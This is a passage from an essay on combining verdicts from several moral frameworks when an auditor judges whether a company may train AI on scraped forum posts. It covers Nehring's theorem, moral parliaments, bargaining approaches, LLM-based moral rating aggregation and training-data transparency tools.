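Under premise voting, the panel approves the practice, although no member could defend the approval as her own view. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes the same pattern in a court deciding whether a defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the damage.

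Such cases are rare on a panel of three. Each judge has eight possible sets of answers to the three conditions, so the panel has 512 possible profiles. In 6 of these, premise voting approves a practice that all three judges reject, and in another 36 it approves one that exactly two reject.

The problem remains if the panel counts the conditions. Each judge thinks the practice meets two of the three conditions, but a panel that votes on each condition separately concludes that the practice meets all three. Nehring notes that with more than two conditions, only a dictatorship can guarantee that the panel's count matches any count its members all agree on.

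If a standard requires K conditions at once, a panel can prevent these reversals by accepting a condition only when more than 1 − 1/K of its judges accept it. As with the supermajority rule described earlier, if the panel accepts every condition, at least one judge must accept them all, so the panel cannot approve a practice that every judge rejects. With three conditions and three frameworks, this threshold requires unanimity on each condition, so every framework has a veto again. The original forum standard has only two conditions, so an ordinary majority is enough.

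### Nehring's theorem

This repair works because every condition in the standard is necessary, but many real standards let strengths offset weaknesses. For example, a regulator could add complete documentation as a fourth condition and approve any practice that meets at least three of the four.

If the judges answer as in the table and all agree that the documentation is incomplete, each finds two conditions met and rejects the practice. But three conditions pass by majority vote, so the panel approves it. Requiring unanimity on each condition would prevent this, but it fails if the judges all agree that the documentation is complete. In that case each judge finds three conditions met and approves the practice, while the panel rejects it because only the documentation condition passes unanimously.

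Suppose a group decides each condition separately and then applies a fixed standard to reach a verdict. Nehring proved that if the standard has at least five conditions, and no single one is enough to guarantee approval or rejection, every rule except dictatorship sometimes overrides a unanimous verdict. He assumes that the group accepts a condition if all its members do, that extra support never makes the group reject a condition, and that meeting a further condition never turns approval into rejection.

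Some simpler standards avoid this problem. If a practice has to meet two conditions out of three, majority voting on each condition never overturns a unanimous verdict. The problem is harder to avoid when a standard combines necessary conditions with interchangeable ones. If a regulator requires permission plus any three of four other conditions, some non-dictatorial rules respect unanimous verdicts, but every such rule lets a single judge decide at least one condition alone.

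The ERS with a cut-off of 4 is a standard of the difficult kind, because it has 23 questions and no single answer settles whether the total exceeds 4. If a panel fills in the questionnaire by voting on each question, any voting rule other than dictatorship will in some cases produce a verdict that every member rejects.

The auditor can avoid the theorem if she stops deciding each condition separately. One option is a rule that picks the consistent set of answers closest to the judges' own. It rejects the practice in the table, because approving it would overrule six of the judges' twelve answers, while adopting any one judge's position would overrule four. The three positions tie, so the auditor gets a verdict without an agreed reason. This rule can overrule a unanimous answer under some standards, but Nehring describes one that never does. It chooses the consistent set whose least popular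 answer has the most support, so it never includes an answer that nobody gave. The drawback is that a judge who changes her mind about permission can change the panel's answer about harm.

### Interests and responsibilities

Nehring thinks that whether it is wrong to override everyone depends on why the group is deciding. Suppose two people are considering an investment that they would share equally. It returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One investor gives the first event a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance, and the other does the reverse. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9% and wants to refuse. But if they average their estimates, they get 50% for each event and 25% for success, so they should invest.

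Nehring thinks they should refuse. The money is theirs, so they have a right to make their own mistakes, and two people can disagree without either being irrational. He takes a different view if the two are trustees managing a child's fund. Trustees' preferences do not matter in themselves, because their estimates serve only as information. Since the events are independent, it should not matter which trustee supplied which estimate, and the fact that both would refuse adds nothing. Nehring accepts the odd consequence that either trustee acting alone ought to refuse an investment that the two together ought to make.

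The three frameworks are more like the trustees. They have no interests of their own, and the auditor who consults them is responsible to the authors and the public. Their verdicts are also value judgments. In *Aggregation of value judgments differs from aggregation of preferences*, Rabinowicz (2016) points out that ranking options by how good they are differs from ranking them by what someone prefers, even if the two rankings look alike. A person may have a claim to get what she prefers, but a theory has no such claim, nor any claim to an equal vote.

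The forum's authors, by contrast, are like the investors. If each author refused permission for a different reason, the company could hardly reply that most of them thought each reason was mistaken.

Nehring's view therefore allows the auditor to override the three judges, but that doesn't mean she should. Suppose each condition initially had a 50% chance of holding, and each judge has a 70% chance of being right about each one, independently of everything else. A two-to-one vote then makes each condition 70% likely, but the chance that all three hold is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. For the practice to be more likely acceptable than not, each judge would have to be right more than 79% of the time. If the auditor instead assumes that exactly one framework is right about everything, the practice has no chance of being acceptable, because every framework rejects it.

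A shared verdict can also be more reliable than the reasons behind it. List imagines a committee of experts who can usually tell when a space shuttle is unsafe, but not which component is faulty. If each expert blames a different part, a majority clears every part, so under premise voting the committee declares the shuttle safe even though every expert thinks it is unsafe.

He also compares two courts whose judges give the same pattern of answers. In one, each judge thinks the defendant committed a different one of three crimes. List would have the court vote on each crime, so the defendant goes free because no crime gets a majority. In the other, each judge finds a different procedural flaw in a trial. List would have the court vote on the conclusion, which gives the defendant a new trial, so both choices protect the defendant.

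An audit that decides whether a company may start training resembles the second case, because any one failure is enough to reject the practice and the authors most need protection. If the regulator wanted to fine the company for something it had already done, the first case would be the better model, because the company could fairly demand that a majority agree on what it did wrong.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

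*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that unanimity has no authority when people agree for conflicting reasons. In its main example, everybody in a small, poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and visitors to end the country's traditional way of life. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to make life only slightly more convenient. Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

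He argues that an observer needs reasons for her verdict, and that other people's preferences are not reasons in themselves. If she may use only their preferences and the reasons behind them, and those reasons conflict, she needs a further principle to choose between them, which unanimity does not provide.

Better information would not always remove the conflict. In a second version, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the first effect and dislike the second. The "sentimentalists" have the opposite preferences, but each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes. An observer who supports the bridge still has to decide which effect is the good one.

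By this standard, the three judges' rejection looks spurious, because each judge objects on grounds that the other two deny. But Mongin adds that spurious unanimity does not commit the observer to the opposite verdict. His argument weakens the case for rejecting the practice but gives the auditor no reason to approve it.

The best reply is that some agreements hold up even when people's reasons conflict. In *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, Metschl describes a test that the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed. Each person keeps her own values, adopts each of the other people's factual beliefs in turn, and checks whether she would still make the same choice. Two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is 90% sure of winning fail the test, since neither would want to fight if he shared his opponent's beliefs. The people who want the bridge also fail, because someone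 who loves the old way of life would oppose the bridge if she expected that way of life to disappear.

The three judges pass a version of this test that uses the company's standard in place of their values. If the deontological judge adopted all the consequentialist's answers about permission, harm and benefit, she would still reject the practice, though now because of harm. The judges also share one reason for rejecting it, that the practice fails at least one condition.

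They pass only because they share a standard. Suppose each judge instead required only the condition she cares about most, which is permission for the deontologist, contained harm for the consequentialist and shared benefit for the virtue ethicist. Their answers would stay the same. But if the deontologist adopted the consequentialist's answers, she would consider the permission adequate and approve the practice, so the agreement would be as fragile as the duellists'.

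Metschl points out that people might insist on their shared choice even if they knew it rested on very different beliefs and values. This reply is strong when applied to the forum's authors, who are deciding about their own work, but weaker when applied to theories.

The consensus against copying books from pirate libraries is firmer. The objections based on duty, on the effects of a general rule and on virtue differ but do not contradict one another, so an auditor can report all three.

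### When a framework's weight depends on the action

An auditor can also override unanimous frameworks by weighting them differently for different options, as happened earlier with practices X and Y. Szabo and Modgil show how this can result from steps that each look reasonable. In their example, a small robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a large stock of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room.

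The robot has 60% credence in act utilitarianism and 40% in a two-level theory, which follows established rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but none that covers the insulin. Both theories rate the left room higher.

However, the robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well. It therefore multiplies its credence in a theory by 0.1 where the theory's rating depends on such predictions, and by 1 where it depends on a rule. It then rescales the weights for each room to add up to 1. For the right room, the weights 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 become about 0.13 and 0.87.

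| Theory | Weight for left room | Rating of left room | Weight for right room | Rating of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although both theories prefer the left room by one point. If both rooms had the same weights, the left room would win by one point, whatever the weights were. The right room wins only because most of its average comes from the theory that rates both rooms highly.

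Szabo and Modgil prove that a reversal is possible whenever one theory rates the worse action higher than another theory rates the better one, provided the circumstances can shift the weights freely. Here the two-level theory gives the right room a 3, and act utilitarianism gives the left room a 1.

They compare the case to Simpson's paradox, using admissions to the University of California, Berkeley as their example. In their account, each department admitted a larger share of its female applicants than of its male ones, but the university as a whole admitted a larger share of men, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to the departments, the right room to the men, and the other room to the women. The right room does better overall because it is, in effect, assessed mostly under the more lenient theory.

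Szabo and Modgil defend the reversal by arguing that fixed weights would ignore how reliable each theory is in the circumstances. But the comparison with Berkeley seems to count against the reversal. To find out whether Berkeley's departments treated women unfairly, people had to look at each department's figures, because the overall figures were misleading. Likewise, the ranking that both theories share seems a better guide than the averages that reverse it.

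Rescaling also hides some of the doubt that the weights are meant to reflect. Both ratings of the left room depend on poor predictions, so the robot cuts both weights by the same factor. Rescaling then restores them to 0.6 and 0.4, as if the predictions were sound.

An auditor who distrusts predictions about a scraped corpus could leave the weight of the consequentialist framework unchanged and ask its judge to consider a wider range of outcomes and revise her risk score. If all the judges still ranked the same practice as less risky, any fixed set of weights would preserve that ranking.

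## What can be reported instead of one number?

The auditor could report each framework's verdict and only the rankings that all the frameworks share, instead of choosing weights. For the forum plan, she would report that the deontological judge rejects it over permission, the consequentialist judge rejects it over harm, and the virtue judge approves it. *MET* (2026), a paper on moral reasoning by language models, includes a similar option in its instructions for handling moral uncertainty. Under that option, the model compares the conclusions of several frameworks "without reducing them to a single metric".

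### Ranking only where the frameworks agree

Separate verdicts are more useful when the company has several plans to choose from. Suppose it considers four versions of the forum plan, and the judges rank them as follows.

| Plan | Deontological | Consequentialist | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only posts whose authors explicitly agree | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Opt-out, with personal stories removed too | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
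| Opt-out, as first proposed | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Opt-out, without the filter | 4th | 4th | 4th |

The consequentialist ranks explicit agreement third because she expects few replies and a poor model. All three judges agree on four of the six pairs of plans. They put the unfiltered plan last, and they prefer removing personal stories to the original proposal. The company can therefore discard two plans, including its own first choice, without weighing permission against harm. It still has to choose between explicit agreement and removing the stories, and the auditor's report doesn't help with that choice.

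A ranking like this cannot be circular, because if every judge ranks A above B and B above C, then every judge ranks A above C. It also never reverses a unanimous ranking, whereas the shifting weights that Szabo and Modgil studied can.

An auditor who ranks only the pairs on which all the frameworks agree gives up one of Arrow's requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Arrow required the result always to be an ordering of the options, so it must rank every pair. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept Arrow's other conditions but allowed gaps in the ranking. He proved that there must then be a group whose shared preferences the collective ranking always follows, and that any pair on which two of its members disagree stays unranked. If the auditor treats the frameworks equally, this group has to include all of them.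 So as long as no framework ranks two plans equally, ranking only the agreed pairs is the only method that treats the frameworks equally and meets Arrow's other conditions.

Other ways of loosening the ranking don't help much. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, let a group prefer one option to another to a degree between 0 and 1, and still derived an oligarchy theorem. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* extends Arrow's theorem to incomplete rankings under certain conditions, even if the group only wants to pick the best options. It also identifies two cases in which independence, unanimity and the absence of a dictator are compatible.

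The number of pairs left unranked depends on how closely the frameworks' rankings are related. If the rankings were unrelated, three frameworks would all agree on a quarter of pairs, and the ten theories behind the ERS would all agree on one pair in 512. Real frameworks agree more often, but adding a theory never increases the number of pairs the auditor can rank, and may reduce it.

### A parliament of theories

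Delegates who can negotiate might settle some of the remaining disagreements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament of theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, worked the idea out in more detail. Their preferred version has four steps:

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it.
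2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises.
3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. A lottery picks the winner, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

The last step, proportional chances voting, is meant to make majorities negotiate, since even a small minority has some chance of getting its way.

With the auditor's earlier credences, the forum parliament has 35 deontological delegates, 40 consequentialist ones and 25 from virtue ethics. If the only options are to train as proposed or not to train, the delegates have nothing to negotiate, and the plan has a 25% chance of approval. Suppose a delegate proposes a compromise in which the company asks for explicit permission to use personal posts, keeps the opt-out for technical ones and removes more identifying details. The table rates each result for each group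 of delegates. Every column has its own scale, from 0 for the worst option to 10 for the best.

| Result | Deontological | Consequentialist | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train as proposed | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Do not train | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Compromise | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Lottery without a deal | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

All the delegates prefer the compromise to the lottery, so they have a reason to agree on it. In an ordinary majority vote, the 75 delegates who oppose the plan could block it and would have no reason to give way. But the deal has to be binding, because the deontological delegates would do even better by voting against training while everyone else kept to the compromise.

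Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with a diner, Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Theories with 40% of her credence permit the pie, theories with 50% permit the linguine, and theories with 30% permit the curry. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry anyway, because no delegate strongly objects to it. The parliament's choice thus depends partly on how much is at stake under each theory. But a theory gets no extra delegates if the stakes under it are enormous, so the method resists fanaticism. Splitting a theory into several versions that agree makes no difference either, because their total number of delegates stays the same.

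The obvious drawback is the lottery. If the delegates can't agree on a compromise, the company has a one in four chance of being allowed to train on the posts, even though frameworks with 75% of the credence reject the plan. An author could fairly object to losing control of her posts in a lottery, and a company could fairly object if it lost and a rival with an identical plan won.

Newberry and Ord's remedy is to let the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, and then choose the option with the most votes. The forum company would get the compromise if the delegates agreed on it and a refusal if they didn't. This works only if the delegates never find out how the decision is really made. One can assume this of imaginary delegates, but a panel of real ethicists would notice after the first few cases.

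The lottery can also bring back contradictions. Suppose the parliament holds a separate draw on each of the three propositions in the forum case. P then has a 65% chance of acceptance, Q 60% and R 25%. The parliament would accept both premises but reject the conclusion 29% of the time (0.65 × 0.60 × 0.75), and accept the conclusion without both premises 15% of the time. Both outcomes contradict the company's standard, and together they occur more than 40% of the time. To avoid this, the delegates must vote once, on complete sets of answers. If they don't reach a deal and the largest group wins, the consequentialist position prevails and the company fails because of harm.

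Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament's choices can also be circular if it decides between two plans at a time. This happens when three equal groups of delegates rank three plans as in Condorcet's paradox. Combining more decisions into one vote reduces the problem, but combining all of them would make the method too complicated to use. Newberry and Ord also admit that there is no agreed best design for a real parliament, so fully specifying the moral one may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

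### Bargaining instead of voting

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces the vote with a formula from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. For each option, including lotteries, the formula takes each theory's gain over the disagreement point, which is what happens if the bargainers fail to agree. It raises each gain to the power of the credence in that theory and multiplies the results. The option with the largest product wins.

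Suppose the disagreement point is the worst available result for each theory, and let x be the chance of approving the forum plan. If the company can only train as proposed or not train, the product is proportional to

(1 − x)<sup>0.35</sup> × (1 − x)<sup>0.40</sup> × x<sup>0.25</sup>

This is largest when x = 0.25, so bargaining gives the same lottery as the parliament. When the compromise is available, its product is 8<sup>0.75</sup> × 6<sup>0.25</sup> = 7.4, compared with 5.7 for the lottery. No other lottery has a higher product than the compromise.

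Like the products of risk scores discussed earlier, the formula needs no common unit. It also avoids their dependence on where a theory's zero lies, because it counts only gains over the disagreement point. But somebody has to choose that point, and the choice can decide the case. If disagreement means that the company does not train, the deontological and consequentialist bargainers already have their best result, so no offer can improve on it and the company gets a refusal instead of a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several natural disagreement points and find none of them uniquely compelling.

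Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, base the disagreement point on property. Each theory's representative owns a share of the decision-maker's resources proportional to the credence in that theory, and may spend it or trade with the others. Someone torn between two charities would normally divide her money between them. A company could similarly train on a quarter of the posts, but this would be a poor compromise for a deontologist, because the company would still wrong every author in that quarter who had not agreed. Kaczmarek and colleagues make the same point about pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, arguing that dangling only his legs over the track would not partly respect his rights.

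When a choice can't be divided, they consider giving each representative a lottery ticket. One of them finds randomising plausible in the trolley case, but another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery, which in the forum case means refusing the plan if there is no deal.

Bargaining can also give different results depending on whether choices are made separately or together, which matters to a regulator with many cases. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters much more, and a commonsense theory, on which the killing matters much more. If she makes the two choices separately, the formula has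 her toss a coin for each. If she makes them together, it follows each theory on the choice that matters most under that theory, so she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should consider together all the choices she can make together. That sounds right for her own life, but a regulator can decide all pending applications together. The deontological bargainers might then accept the forum plan in exchange for rejecting another company's plan. Whether the people who wrote the forum posts kept control of them would depend on which other companies had applied that month.

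Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the later version of the paper concludes that bargaining is neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

The choice of procedure matters in practice too. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets donors fill a parliament with delegates and see how it would divide money among charitable projects. Its designers based one parliament on a survey of effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and applied several procedures to the same delegates. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gave the money to projects on shrimp welfare and AI, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting and Nash bargaining spread the money widely. An auditor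 who published only the parliament's decision would therefore leave out the choice of procedure, which matters as much as the weights in a score. Rethink Priorities also warn that the tool may not suit deontological views, because it represents each view by how much value it gives to different things, while deontologists may care more about what is permissible.

### A distribution over theories

The auditor could also describe a case without deciding it. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) represent a case by three numbers that add up to 1, one each for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. Each combination is a point in a triangle they call the normative ethics simplex. A point near a corner belongs mainly to one framework, and a point near the middle belongs to all three.

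The researchers collected 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 narrower theories such as rule utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care. Most sources were personal stories from online discussion forums, and when the researchers could not find enough, they generated more cases with a DeepSeek language model. They used DeepSeek V3 to assign the three numbers because its scores came closest to those of human annotators, and then treated its scores as the true values. They trained a classifier to identify the narrower theory from a case's text, its three numbers and details such as the agent's intention and the severity of the consequences.

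| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text, details and theory scores | 88.89% |
| Text and details | 85.56% |
| Text and theory scores | 81.11% |
| Text only | 77.78% |

Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the classifier learned to tell the theories apart. The evidence that the theory scores help is weaker. All four percentages match whole numbers of cases out of 90, which suggests that the test set had 90 cases. If so, the classifier got only three more cases right when the scores were added to the text and details.

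The accuracy also concerns which theory best fits a case, not whether a verdict is right. The forum plan might get 0.5 for deontology, 0.3 for consequentialism and 0.2 for virtue ethics because its description is mostly about consent. These scores would not show the company whether a deontologist approves, because a plan that asked every author for explicit permission is also about consent and could get the same scores. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not resolve conflicts between theories. It may be more useful for sorting cases, as they suggest, by sending those with no clear classification to a person.

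A distribution over verdicts would be more informative for the company than a single number. The auditor's credences would give 35% to rejection because of permission, 40% to rejection because of harm, and 25% to approval. Each possibility is consistent, and the company can see both how much support its plan has and why it might be rejected. But the auditor has to supply the credences, and a regulator still has to decide what to do with a plan that has 25% support.

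### Whose judgments do combined ratings express?

So far the auditor has had to work out each framework's verdict herself. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave this task to several language models and combined their answers. They took 42,501 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had a model write a neutral summary of each. Four or five models then rated, from 0 to 1, how acceptable the behaviour was from the standpoints of justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality.

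For each standpoint, a statistical procedure estimates the probability that the behaviour is acceptable and how reliable each model is. It starts with a guess about the models' reliability, uses it to estimate the probabilities, uses those to improve the reliability estimates, and repeats until the figures barely change. Models whose ratings clearly separate acceptable from unacceptable cases get more influence. To test the procedure, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Because the fake model's answers were so extreme, a simple average followed them more closely than it followed those of any real model. The procedure gave the fake model almost no influence.

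The models agreed less about some theories than others. Llama 2 13B's F1 score, which measures agreement from 0 to 100%, was 75% against the consensus of four models for justice but only 38% for deontology. Yuan and colleagues then adjusted how the model represents the words for deontology, which raised its score to 59%. The same adjustment failed in a group of four Llama models, whose ratings were too uncertain and too different to form a useful consensus. Across the dilemmas, the combined ratings for justice and virtue had a correlation of 0.83, while those for deontology and utilitarianism had a correlation of only 0.55, the lowest of any pair.

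For the forum plan, this method would produce five numbers, so it preserves disagreement between moral theories and removes disagreement between models. But the judgments it combines all come from models. Yuan and colleagues measure success by agreement with the models' consensus, not with human judgments or with philosophers who hold the theories, and they say they are looking for coherence rather than correctness. If all the models get deontology wrong in the same way, the procedure will rate them as reliable. The models in the study are now several generations old, and newer ones may well apply the theories more accurately, but the judgments would still come from models. An auditor of training data has particular reason to be careful about this, because the developers of such models have an interest in which practices count as acceptable.

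The original paradox can occur even within one framework. If three models apply different interpretations of deontology and each answers the forum questions consistently, a majority can still accept each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion.

### What people publish about training data

Only some of the tools already in use for training data produce an overall score. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. A datasheet records why and how a dataset's creators collected it, what it contains, and whether the people in it consented and can withdraw consent. Neither datasheets nor the training data summaries that the EU now requires include an overall score.

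The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index publishes both a total out of 100 and the result for each of its 100 indicators. Developers averaged about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, but the companies and indicators also changed between the two editions. The index measures disclosure, so a company can gain points for explaining how it obtained its data even if it had no right to use that data.

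A certificate gives only a yes or no. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that started certifying models in 2024, requires training material to be owned or licensed by the developer, in the public domain, or under a suitable open licence. This requirement works like a veto, and it addresses only one part of what the three frameworks cover.

| Tool | Total or verdict | Separate parts | What the forum company would get |
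|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | No | Yes | A description of the notice, the opt-out and the filter |
| EU summary | No | Yes | An account of where the text came from |
| Transparency index | Yes | Yes | Points for disclosing these facts |
| Certificate | Yes | No | Almost certainly a refusal, since silence is not a licence |

None of these tools gives separate verdicts from different moral theories. A datasheet comes closest to what the auditor needs, because each judge could read the same facts and reach her own conclusion.

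### The case for publishing a total

Separate parts are not always enough for a regulator. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that the purpose of a theory of moral uncertainty is to recommend a concrete plan of action, and a list of conflicting verdicts does not do that. Suppose the regulator has 100 practices to review and enough staff to inspect ten. The practices form 4,950 pairs, and if the three frameworks' rankings were unrelated, about 3,700 of those pairs would stay unranked. She will still pick ten, and without a published formula, she or one of her staff will weigh permission against harm in a way that nobody outside the office can check.

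Critics can at least check a published formula. Readers can see the error in the ERS's harm formula only because Khan and Prithula printed the formula, the weights and the answers. Nobody could have recalculated anything from a paragraph of general impressions about Alpha and Beta.

This is a good argument for using a total to decide whom to inspect first, since a mistake there mostly wastes an inspector's time. It is a much weaker argument for using one to decide whether a company may train, since a mistake there can take away authors' control of their work. For that decision, the separate verdicts should come first.

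A regulator who publishes a total can also show how far it depends on her weights. For example, she could publish the credence at which the choice between the licensed and scraped corpora changes, and how that credence varies with the exchange rate between the frameworks. Readers who disagree with her weights could then work out which corpus to choose under their own.
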